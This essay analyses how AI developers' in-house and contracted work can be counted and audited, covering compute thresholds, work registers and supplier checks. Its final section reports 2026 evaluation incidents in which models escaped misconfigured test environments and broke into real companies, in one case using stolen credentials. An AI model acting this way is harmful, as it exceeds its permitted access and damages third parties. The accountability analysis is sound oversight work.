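When a developer buys a finished dataset, the invoice may not show how many hours people worked on it. Suppose a vendor's experts spend 250,000 hours writing medical questions and the vendor sells copies to five developers. An industry total would omit those hours if no developer counted them, and would include 1.25 million hours if all five counted them in full. Assigning 50,000 hours to each developer would make the total correct, but every developer's figure would change if the vendor sold a copy to a sixth.

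The in-house share covers only work done for the developer, but this vendor made the dataset for anyone who would pay. It would be better to leave the hours out of the share and report them separately.

Labour is even harder to trace when a developer trains on the outputs of another company's model. In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually more capable. People may have spent years writing and rating the examples that shaped the teacher. Suppose a developer uses 500 full-time-equivalent employees and 500 full-time-equivalent raters from a vendor, so its in-house share is 50%. If it replaced all the raters with outputs from a rival's model, its share would rise to 100%, even though it would still depend on other people's labour.

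European rules make some of these sources visible. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, including private datasets and synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* adds that developers must identify the models that generated synthetic data and indicate whether they licensed content commercially. These disclosures can alert a reader to hidden labour, but they don't show how many hours it took.

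Many companies haven't published a summary. In late August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published one nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### When a supplier changes owner

Buying a larger stake in a vendor can turn contracted work into in-house work on paper, even if the work stays the same. Under the 2023 US survey's majority-ownership rule, Meta's 49% stake left Scale AI an outside supplier. Suppose a company owns 49% of a vendor and spends $600 million on its own research and $200 million on the vendor's. Its in-house share is 75%. If it raised its stake to 51%, the share would be 100%.

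Majority ownership is a sensible test of who controls a company, but a smaller stake can still matter, as Google's reported plan to stop working with Scale shows.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, shows why the developer's boundary also matters. Any work Cursor does on xAI's models becomes in-house when the purchase takes effect if xAI's boundary includes the whole SpaceX group, but remains contract work if the boundary includes only xAI, because Cursor is then a separate company with the same owner. Cursor also has its own product to maintain, so adding its entire staff to xAI's in-house total would overstate their work on xAI's models.

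The price of buying a company does not belong in either the in-house or the contractor total, because it pays for ownership that may last for decades, not for a year of work.

### Breaks in a time series

A change in a company's boundaries can also look like a trend in how it splits work. The invented developer with 2,000 research employees has an in-house share of hours of 48.2%. Suppose it buys the vendor that supplies half of its data contractors' hours (1.8 million a year). The contractors are still freelancers, so if the developer counts only employees as in-house, the share stays at 48.2%, leaving aside the vendor's own managers. If it counts all work supplied by companies in its group, the share rises to 72.3%.

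If the purchase were on 1 July, the in-house share for that year would be 60.2%. A three-year chart would then show 48.2%, 60.2% and 72.3%, as if the developer were steadily bringing work in-house, although the same people did the same work throughout. The developer could prevent this misreading by publishing figures for all three years under both the old and the new boundary.

Changes in definitions cause similar breaks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a model's training to help decide whether the EU's AI Act covers it. The Commission raised the threshold from 10²² operations in the draft to 10²³ in the final text, as shown in *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The threshold was still 10²³ in July 2026, according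 to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The guidelines list eight models that the Commission examined when it set the threshold. All eight used more than 10²² operations, but one language model used only 7.5 × 10²². A count of models above the threshold would have been lower under the final rule than under the draft, even though no model had changed.

### Work in several countries

Suppose an American developer employs 1,000 researchers in the United States and 400 at a subsidiary in Dublin. The 2023 US survey covers staff worldwide, so the developer would report 1,400 people. The subsidiary would report the same 400 to Ireland's statistics office. Adding the two returns would give 1,800 researchers instead of 1,400.

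An analyst could avoid the double count by using only each country's domestic figure. But that would omit any team in a country that does not survey business research, or whose survey does not cover the subsidiary.

Staff and computers can also be in different countries. If the Dublin researchers train a model on machines in Texas, the developer should record the labour in Ireland and the computing in the United States. A register of data centres or a list of staff, used alone, would leave out one country's part in the work.

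Payments within the company can create another double count. Suppose the Dublin subsidiary pays its American parent $50 million to use the machines, which cost the parent $50 million to run. If both companies report $50 million of computing costs, the total is $100 million. The group's consolidated accounts would cancel the payment, but an analyst who adds up separate national returns has to find and remove it.

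### Splitting below a threshold

A rule that covers only large items can miss work that a company splits into smaller ones. If a developer records only contracts worth at least $1 million, 50 contracts of $900,000 each would leave $45 million unrecorded. This could happen even if the developer isn't trying to hide the work, for instance because it prefers small specialist firms.

Splitting computing between suppliers has a similar effect. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate how much computing each customer uses. A customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run on a cloud company's machines, even if the company doesn't know what the customer is running. But a developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally between two cloud companies. Each would see 6 × 10²⁵ and neither would know the whole run had passed 10²⁶,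 so a regulator would need to combine their figures.

### What counts towards a computing threshold

Training compute is one area where regulators have written rules for split work. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its developer has extra duties. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. The comparison below draws on the European Commission's guidelines and on the unofficial copy of SB 53 in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

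| Computing | EU guidelines, for the 10²⁵ threshold | SB 53, for the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts, including discarded data | No explicit rule |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Need not count | No explicit rule |
| Evaluation and red teaming | Need not count | No explicit rule |
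| Work by another firm on the developer's behalf | Treated as development of the same model | No explicit rule |
| Modification by an independent firm | The firm generally becomes responsible if it uses more than a third of the original computing | No separate threshold |

The Commission's general principle is that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. The rule has no exception for a vendor's private synthetic data, so a developer that buys such data would need to know or estimate how much computing the vendor used to generate it.

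*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to this rule. It argues that tracing the computing behind the synthetic part of a dataset is technically infeasible, because developers rarely use an entire generated dataset. The Commission kept the rule but allows estimates with a 30% error margin. This concession is reasonable, but it makes results close to the threshold uncertain, since a developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

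The guidelines also exclude exploratory research that contributes only through what people learn from it. A developer might therefore use far more computing on a project than it counts towards the threshold. Because the guidelines exclude evaluation too, the regulatory figure can't be used to work out how much computing went to safety work.

### When another firm modifies the model

Under the EU guidelines, work that another firm does on behalf of the original developer counts as part of the same model's development, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by hiring a contractor for the last stage of training. But an independent firm that modifies the model generally becomes the provider, the company legally responsible for the modified model, only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did.

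The one-third rule can produce odd results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an independent firm modifies it with another 1.2 × 10²⁵. The firm would probably not become the provider, because it used only a fifth of the original amount. If it had used the same 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new general-purpose model from scratch, it would have passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

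The outcome can reverse if the modifying firm neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original developer used. In that case, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The firm's 1.2 × 10²⁵ is well above that, so it would become the provider.

Several independent firms could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computing. None would pass the one-third threshold, even though together they might change the model a great deal. But the threshold is only indicative, and the Commission assesses each case separately by whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer AI Office guidance under which responsibility may also depend on who operationally controls the resulting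 system.

SB 53 is less clear about such cases. It counts the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward a model's computing total. But it defines a frontier developer by how much computing a person or company has used or intends to use. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and an independent company adds 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. On a narrow reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much itself. A broader reading would count the original run toward the second company's total, making it a frontier developer.

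Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company would clearly be responsible, since it added 71% of the original computing.

SB 53 is also unclear about how to treat a training run that a developer splits among its subsidiaries. The law includes affiliates' revenue in its test for whether a frontier developer is "large", but its compute test has no similar provision.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for modifications. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill, describes a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model is covered, and this review would be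 a good occasion to settle how to count split work.

### Loopholes and proposed remedies

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the technical costs and computing that a developer puts into a finished system. Its main concern is distillation, and its example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That figure excluded the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 was partly distilled.

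In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a private teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 2 × 10²⁴ to generate examples from it, and trains a student on them with 4 × 10²⁴. Under the final EU guidelines, the student's total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. Counting the teacher's training as well would raise the total to 5.6 × 10²⁵.

In the revised version of their paper, accepted by a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Casper and colleagues credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models. The final guidelines exclude them, so the loophole that most concerned Casper and colleagues remains for the student model. The rules would still apply to the teacher itself if the developer put it on the EU market.

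Counting the teacher's training is a sound way to judge how much computing went into one model, but it would cause double counting in an industry total. If the developer made three students from the same teacher, their totals would together include 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations of teacher training, when only 5 × 10²⁵ took place. A regulator adding up models' totals would have to record each teacher once and link the students to it.

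Casper and colleagues also want to treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. This would stop two partners from each training half of a model and reporting separately, but it might not cover companies that cooperate without a formal agreement.

Free, openly available models and data would be exempt, because their records are often poor and anyone can use them. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and then leaving its cost out of the finished one. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months. A developer could wait seven months, but the delay would set it back in such a fast-moving field.

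Another proposal is to set separate thresholds for cost and computing, with either one enough for a model to be covered. Human-written data is expensive but uses almost no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. If the only threshold were for computing, a developer could stay below it by buying more human work. SB 1047's main test required a model to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and a cost of $100 million, so a model below either limit would not have met it.

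Developers would also have to give regulators a report that states, for each activity, the purpose, the calculation, the estimates used and the reason for any exemption. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this could be burdensome and could expose sensitive information. The report would still be the most useful of their remedies for measuring split work, because a regulator could see which activities a developer had left out and recalculate the total under a different rule.

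Such a report still wouldn't show who did the work. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, and their proposed items don't include which firm carried out each activity. If regulators added the firm's name and the hours worked, they could use the report to check a developer's in-house share.

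## Recording the split inside a company and auditing the record

A developer can tell a regulator which firm did each piece of work, and for how many hours, only if it records this as the work goes on. It could keep a work register that lists all its development and safety work and shows who did each piece, where they did it and who directed them. Building a register takes six steps, and the developer probably already has most of the records it needs.

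### Building the register

The developer first has to list the work, which means deciding what one entry covers. Bodkin and colleagues define a useful unit, the contribution, in their proposal for testing whether researchers understand the work they approve. A contribution is a meaningful piece of R&D that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, or the addition of a new dataset. One contribution can include hundreds of agent runs, so heavy use of agents wouldn't fill the register with thousands of entries. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much AI did.

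Employees and several suppliers may work on the same contribution, so the register needs a separate entry for each combination of employer, director and place. Ongoing work, such as monitoring a released model for misuse, could have one entry per team per quarter.

The second step is to attach evidence. Payroll shows whom the developer employs, but often not what they worked on. Supplier payments show what the developer bought, and contracts show who had the right to give instructions. Access records show which outsiders could log in or enter the building, and computing logs show which account started a job and on whose machines it ran. Access records are especially useful for finding people the developer doesn't pay, such as a research fellow on a non-profit's stipend.

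Third, the developer names the employer, the director and the operator for each entry. The contract doesn't always show who directed the work. A vendor may formally control its graders while the developer's managers give them new tasks every morning, so someone should also ask the people involved.

The fourth step is to allocate mixed work. All hours spent on ratings that serve both usefulness and safety can go into the mixed class. When employees split their week between projects, their hours need to be divided between those projects. Their managers can estimate the split each month, while they still remember it.

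An entry for the medication ratings described earlier might look like this. All the details are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and period | 0417, April to June 2026 |
| Work | Rating of medical answers for accuracy and risk of overdose |
| Accountable person | Head of the developer's health data team |
| Employer | None; vendor A pays the raters as freelancers |
| Director | Vendor A, using the developer's written guide |
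| Place or system | Vendor A's platform |
| Class | Mixed development and safety work |
| Hours | 12,000, estimated from completed tasks, give or take 10% |
| Cost | $1.2 million |
| Evidence | Contract, three invoices, vendor's task records |
| Access to the developer's systems | Two of vendor A's managers |
| Subcontractors | None, according to vendor A |
| Linked entry | 0418, in which two employees wrote the guide |

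The fifth step is to reconcile the register with the accounts. The hypothetical developer with 2,000 research employees pays its data vendors $360 million a year. If the vendor entries in its register add up to only $336 million, it must explain the other $24 million. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because an invoice for December's work can arrive in January. Some of the money may have gone to software. But if all of it went to unrecorded labour at $100 an hour, the register is missing 240,000 hours.

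Finally, the developer publishes the share with its boundary, unit and error range. Employees did 49.8% of the hours in the register. Adding the 240,000 hours lowers this to 48.2%. The vendors' hours are also estimates, and if they could all be 10% too high or too low, the range widens to about 46% to 52%. The developer could write, "Employees did 46% to 52% of the hours of human work on development and safety in 2026. Everyone not on our payroll counts as a contractor. The figure excludes AI agents."

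### How a similar record went wrong

US intelligence agencies have kept a comparable list for years, and their experience shows how hard this can be. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the list in *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014). It covered "core contract personnel", who typically work alongside government staff and do similar jobs, such as analysing intelligence. It left out contractors who provide ordinary commercial services, such as guarding buildings. The intelligence community's personnel office began compiling the list in fiscal year 2007 because Congress was concerned that the agencies relied too heavily on contractors and couldn't account for their number and cost.

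GAO took 287 records from the lists that eight civilian agencies and offices, including the CIA and FBI, submitted for fiscal years 2010 and 2011. The records covered 222 contracts or purchase orders. GAO compared each record with documents such as contracts and invoices, and accepted a spending figure if it was within 10% of the amount in the documents.

| Information checked | Result for the 287 records |
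|---|---|
| Money committed to the contract | Documents supported 62%, 21% were wrong by more than 10%, and 17% lacked complete documents |
| Number of contractors, in full-time equivalents | 37% lacked the documents needed for a check |
| Reason for using contractors | About 40% had no supporting evidence |
| Main type of work | Documents supported almost all, but at least 128 entries left out some of the services |

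These rates apply only to the sampled records, partly because the sample did not include the agencies' most sensitive contracts. A missing document also doesn't prove that a figure was wrong. Even so, the agencies did much better at describing the work than at counting the people who did it.

One cause was that they counted people in four ways. Some used the hours they expected when they awarded the contract, and others used the hours on the contractor's invoices. A third method was to count the people present on a chosen day and add approved vacancies, and a fourth was to divide spending by an average hourly rate. For one contract, the invoiced hours gave 16 full-time equivalents and the expected hours would have given 27. If 16 employees had worked alongside those contractors, the in-house share would have been 50% using invoiced hours or 37% using expected hours.

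Definitions also changed. The personnel office told Congress that the number of core contractors at the civilian agencies had fallen by about 30% between fiscal years 2009 and 2011. GAO found that new definitions and better data systems accounted for a significant part of the reduction. One agency, for example, had stopped counting its IT help-desk contractors.

Other causes were more mundane. Officials typed in figures by hand, and two agencies left out contracts that had ended before the reporting date. Under some fixed-price contracts, an agency paid for a result and never learned how many people had produced it. Staff who had prepared earlier lists had left without recording their methods, and officials at one agency thought it could take months to reconstruct the count for its larger contracts. GAO had planned to go back to 2007 but couldn't assess the first three years, partly because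 some agencies no longer had their submissions.

GAO later closed five of its ten recommendations as implemented and five as not implemented, counting one recommendation separately for each agency that received it. A directive revised in August 2015 requires the personnel office to issue guidance on who counts as a core contractor, review the agencies' methods and check at least two agencies' lists for accuracy each year. At that minimum rate, checking all 17 organisations in the intelligence community at the time of the review would take nine years. Since fiscal year 2014, the agencies have also had to identify up to three types of work for each contract and note whether any of it is critical. But the office never required them to assess which functions should go to employees and which to contractors, and instead removed the directive's section on workforce planning.

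A frontier developer could avoid many of these problems by choosing one way to count hours before the first year begins and keeping the calculations with each entry. Fixed-price contracts would still be a problem unless the developer made suppliers report their hours as a condition of payment.

### Checking the entries

An auditor can test a register by choosing entries at random and tracing each one to its evidence. If 5% of the entries are wrong, each has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one error is:

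*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95.4%*

An auditor who finds no errors in 60 entries can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Detecting rarer errors requires a much larger sample. If only 1% of entries are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 45.3% chance of including at least one error, and the auditor would need 299 entries to raise that chance to 95%. These calculations assume that the register is large, that the auditor rather than the developer chooses the entries, and that the auditor recognises every error in the sample.

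A simple random sample treats errors in large and small entries alike. If ten entries in a register of 1,000 accounted for half of the hours, a random sample of 60 would miss all ten about 54% of the time. The auditor should therefore check every very large entry and a random sample of the rest.

### Finding work that is missing

An auditor who samples the register can't find work that nobody entered in it. The intelligence review had the same limit, because GAO couldn't identify contracts that the agencies hadn't reported. To find missing work, an auditor needs lists that other people compiled for other purposes.

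Suppose the finance department's payment records list 400 outside engagements, the security department's access records list 300, and 240 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 460 different engagements. The auditor can look for each one in the register, and any that is missing should probably have been recorded there.

The overlap also allows an estimate of how many engagements are on neither list. The access records include 240 of the 400 paid engagements, or 60%. If they include 60% of all engagements, the total is 500:

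*400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500*

That leaves 40 on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change an engagement's chance of being on the other. This will often be false, because a large project in the developer's office tends to produce both payments and access records, while a small informal one may produce neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low, so the true total might be 600, with 140 engagements missing.

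The formula can also overestimate the total. Data vendors are paid but may not need a login, while unpaid evaluators do need one. If only 200 engagements were on both lists, the lists would contain 500 different engagements, and the formula would give 600 even if no others existed. Spelling a supplier's name differently on the two lists also raises the estimate, because the auditor misses a match.

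Estimating on-site and remote work separately would reduce some of this bias. It wouldn't help with an outside team that tests a model for free on its own computers, since that team could never be on either list. The legal department's confidentiality agreements would be a good third list, because even an unpaid tester usually has to sign one. The auditor would also have to estimate the size of the missing engagements, since 40 of 500 engagements could account for much less than 8% of the hours.

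### Asking the suppliers

Financial auditors often write to a company's banks and suppliers, who reply directly to the auditor so that the company can't alter the answers. The auditor of a work register could ask each data vendor how many people worked for the developer, for how many hours, where, and through which subcontractors. Asking vendors to fill in the figures themselves is better than asking them to confirm the register's figures, because a busy vendor might approve a wrong number without checking.

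The auditor should ask suppliers about their entries in the register, which can show whether the developer overstated the work. The auditor should also ask each supplier for a list of all its engagements with the developer and look for each one in the register, to find any that the developer left out. These checks should include suppliers with small or zero recorded payments, because the register could be missing a large amount of their work.

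An auditor can't use confirmation to find a supplier that nobody has told them about. Confirmation is also weaker evidence when the developer and the vendor both benefit from the same wrong answer, as they might if the developer directed freelancers whom the vendor claimed to manage.

Many suppliers already have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over security and sometimes other matters, such as confidentiality and privacy. If the company relies on a subcontractor, the report can use one of two methods. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the subcontractor's service and the controls the company expects it to have, but the accountant doesn't test those controls. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also examines the subcontractor's controls, which requires the subcontractor's cooperation.

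The difference matters for the vendor in the earlier example, which passed $60 million of a $100 million job to a second firm. The vendor could have an excellent carve-out report even though nobody had tested the second firm, which did most of the work. The developer would need to get the second firm's own report.

A SOC 2 report doesn't count hours, so it can't confirm what share of the work is done in-house. But a register could usefully borrow a distinction from these reports by showing, for each supplier, whether the auditor examined the subcontractors' records or relied on the main supplier's total.

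### How much access the auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of developers' safety and security claims. At higher levels, auditors see more and accept less without checking it. The table shows the access most relevant to a work register, with cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues call loose and very uncertain.

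| Level | Time and cost | Relevant access | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Records of computing use and decisions, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs |
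| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Collusion between several parties, tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, an auditor would mostly have to trust that the register is accurate. At the second, the auditor could take random samples and compare lists, but would have to negotiate access to payroll and supplier payment records, which aren't listed for that level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the third and fourth not yet feasible. A realistic audit could therefore catch careless record-keeping but probably not a determined effort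 to hide work.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and might gain from more demand for audits, but the paper is quite frank about what each level would miss.

They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but gives a misleading picture of the company. For example, an auditor might find no mistakes in any entry for a developer's best-known product, while an internal research model used different vendors and had hardly any records. The sample should therefore cover the whole company, including unreleased models.

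If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors can. For a register, the auditor could widen the published range to include every plausible answer for the hours it wasn't allowed to check. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Buying a data vendor would be such a change.

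A company's internal audit department is not independent enough to audit this record, in their view. Embedded evaluators already have some of the necessary access, but they are currently assigned to examine models and safety practices, not supplier payments.

### Undeclared sites

A register could also leave out an entire data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study this problem for agreements between countries in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet been formally peer-reviewed. They distinguish checking the computing a party has declared from looking for computing it has not. Undeclared computing could take place at a hidden data centre or alongside declared work at a known one.

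At a known site, an inspector can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs cover 6.3 million and the chips were idle or under repair for 0.4 million, 0.5 million are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 700 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the expected total from physical measurements such as power use, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the operator's logs.

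They describe six approaches that could eventually work largely independently of one another. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public information could supplement them.

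It will probably be possible to evade the built-in features and external devices until researchers solve several hard problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A company's auditor cannot draw on an intelligence agency and would have to rely mainly on staff interviews, leases, electricity bills and the cloud companies' own records.

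Baker and colleagues point out that a verification scheme is only as strong as its weakest part, so perfect logs from every known data centre are of little use if a developer can train its model somewhere else. Their methods are designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a small external site could escape notice.

Human work is harder still to detect from outside, because five hundred freelancers grading answers at home need no specialised chips or unusual amounts of electricity. An auditor looking for them would have to rely on payments, supplier records and people willing to talk.

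### Confidentiality and cost

A complete register would contain suppliers' prices, which rivals would like to see, and the details that make a full public breakdown risky. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only a few of them under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies already use similar arrangements when they examine each other's records before a merger.

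Dividing the records among several auditors would limit what any one of them could leak, but it would also make double counting harder to spot. An auditor that worked for several developers could notice that two of them had each counted all the labour behind the same dataset, but it might also reveal one developer's secrets to another.

The intelligence review shows that an auditor can publish useful results without the sensitive figures. The number of contractors was classified, so GAO left it out of the public version but still reported how many records were wrong or undocumented. A developer's auditor could publish the in-house share, its range and the error rates without naming any suppliers.

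Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some figures on AI research confidentially and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Releasing only totals would give individual companies limited protection because there are so few frontier developers. If a total covered three of them, any two could pool their figures and calculate the third's.

Keeping the register would probably cost more than auditing it. If each of the invented developer's 2,000 employees spent ten minutes a week recording their work, this would take 15,000 hours a year and cost about $5 million. That is 0.3% of the company's spending on labour, but five times the lowest estimate for a second-level audit. Having managers complete one entry per project would be cheaper, though they would have to guess more of the hours.

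The burden would be heavier for a small evaluator that had to answer questions from several developers' auditors. Auditors could reduce it by agreeing on one standard form and by sampling small contracts instead of checking them all. Exempting small contracts completely would be a mistake, because a developer could split a large contract into small ones to avoid the audit.

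## What the testing failures of 2026 show about divided responsibility

A contractor can do very little of a developer's work and still be involved in serious harm. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests set up by the same external evaluator, the Israeli startup Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The simulated networks had been connected to the internet by mistake.

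### How Anthropic and Irregular divided the work

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of who did what. Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic supplied the models and switched off their usual safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. In its prompt, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could search.

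Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew about it until July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, also describes the connection as unintentional. Irregular wants clearer communication with customers about how each test is set up. Neither account includes what the companies had told each other about internet access, so an outsider can't tell whether Irregular overlooked an instruction or Anthropic never gave one.

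In one test, Irregular's engineers gave the fictional target company a name that matched a real website. They normally check for such matches but missed this one. Over four runs, a model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Two other tests each led to a break-in at a different organisation.

Anthropic or Irregular could have noticed the intrusions much earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have more thoroughly reviewed the network logs or the transcripts, which record what each model did. It began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day Anthropic had found six harmful runs among 141,006, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one when it published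 its account. The other two hadn't detected the intrusions.

Routine checks were unlikely to find any of the six runs among the 141,006. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests had ended. A random 1% sample would have had a 5.9% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 46.9% chance.

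In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic employees found a set that the company's special search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The total is therefore seven runs in four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular.

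METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. Its staff can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and interview Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on research at Anthropic was a separate project. Preparations for METR's investigation had already exposed an incident that Anthropic's search had missed, which is a good argument for outside review.

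### One supplier, four developers

Irregular's investigation found that other customers' models had also attacked real targets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. After one of Meta's models broke into another company, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported an unnamed source's claim that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

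Google's model broke into three companies (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). Google said the model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
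| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | Mid-September |

Accounts differ on how many incidents there were. Irregular says all of the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's account.

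The developers' own figures add up to nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real website, so two or more developers may have reported break-ins at the same company, and an industry total of victims could count that company more than once.

A reader could not tell from the developers' in-house shares that all four relied on Irregular. Suppose four developers each buy 10% of their testing from outside. Each reports an in-house share of 90%, whether they use four different suppliers or all use the same one. If each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and faults are independent, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 1 in 160,000 with separate suppliers and 1 in 20 with a shared one.

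Sharing a supplier has some advantages. If four developers use separate suppliers, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 18.5%, compared with 5% if they share one. A shared supplier can also warn everyone quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it could disable the faulty test for all its customers at once. If OpenAI had used a different supplier with the same fault, it might have had to find the problem itself.

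Only Irregular could know about all the affected customers, and it left public disclosure to them. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that in early August the company would not say whether any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Google already knew by then that its model was involved. Later in August, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google's case did not become public for about another month.

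Google told the Wall Street Journal that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out the long gap between the first disclosure and the last. An evaluator can reasonably let a customer disclose a problem first, but seven weeks is too long when other companies may be using similar tests.

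Each developer's work register would name Irregular, but it wouldn't list Irregular's other customers. A regulator or auditor with access to several registers could find the overlap by matching supplier names. Asking Irregular for a confidential list of its customers would be simpler.

Outside evaluators are also targets for attackers because they have access to developers' models. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March. The key was for models already available to the public, and METR believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model could be much more damaging, and an evaluator that works for several developers may hold several such keys.

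### Did outsourcing cause the harm?

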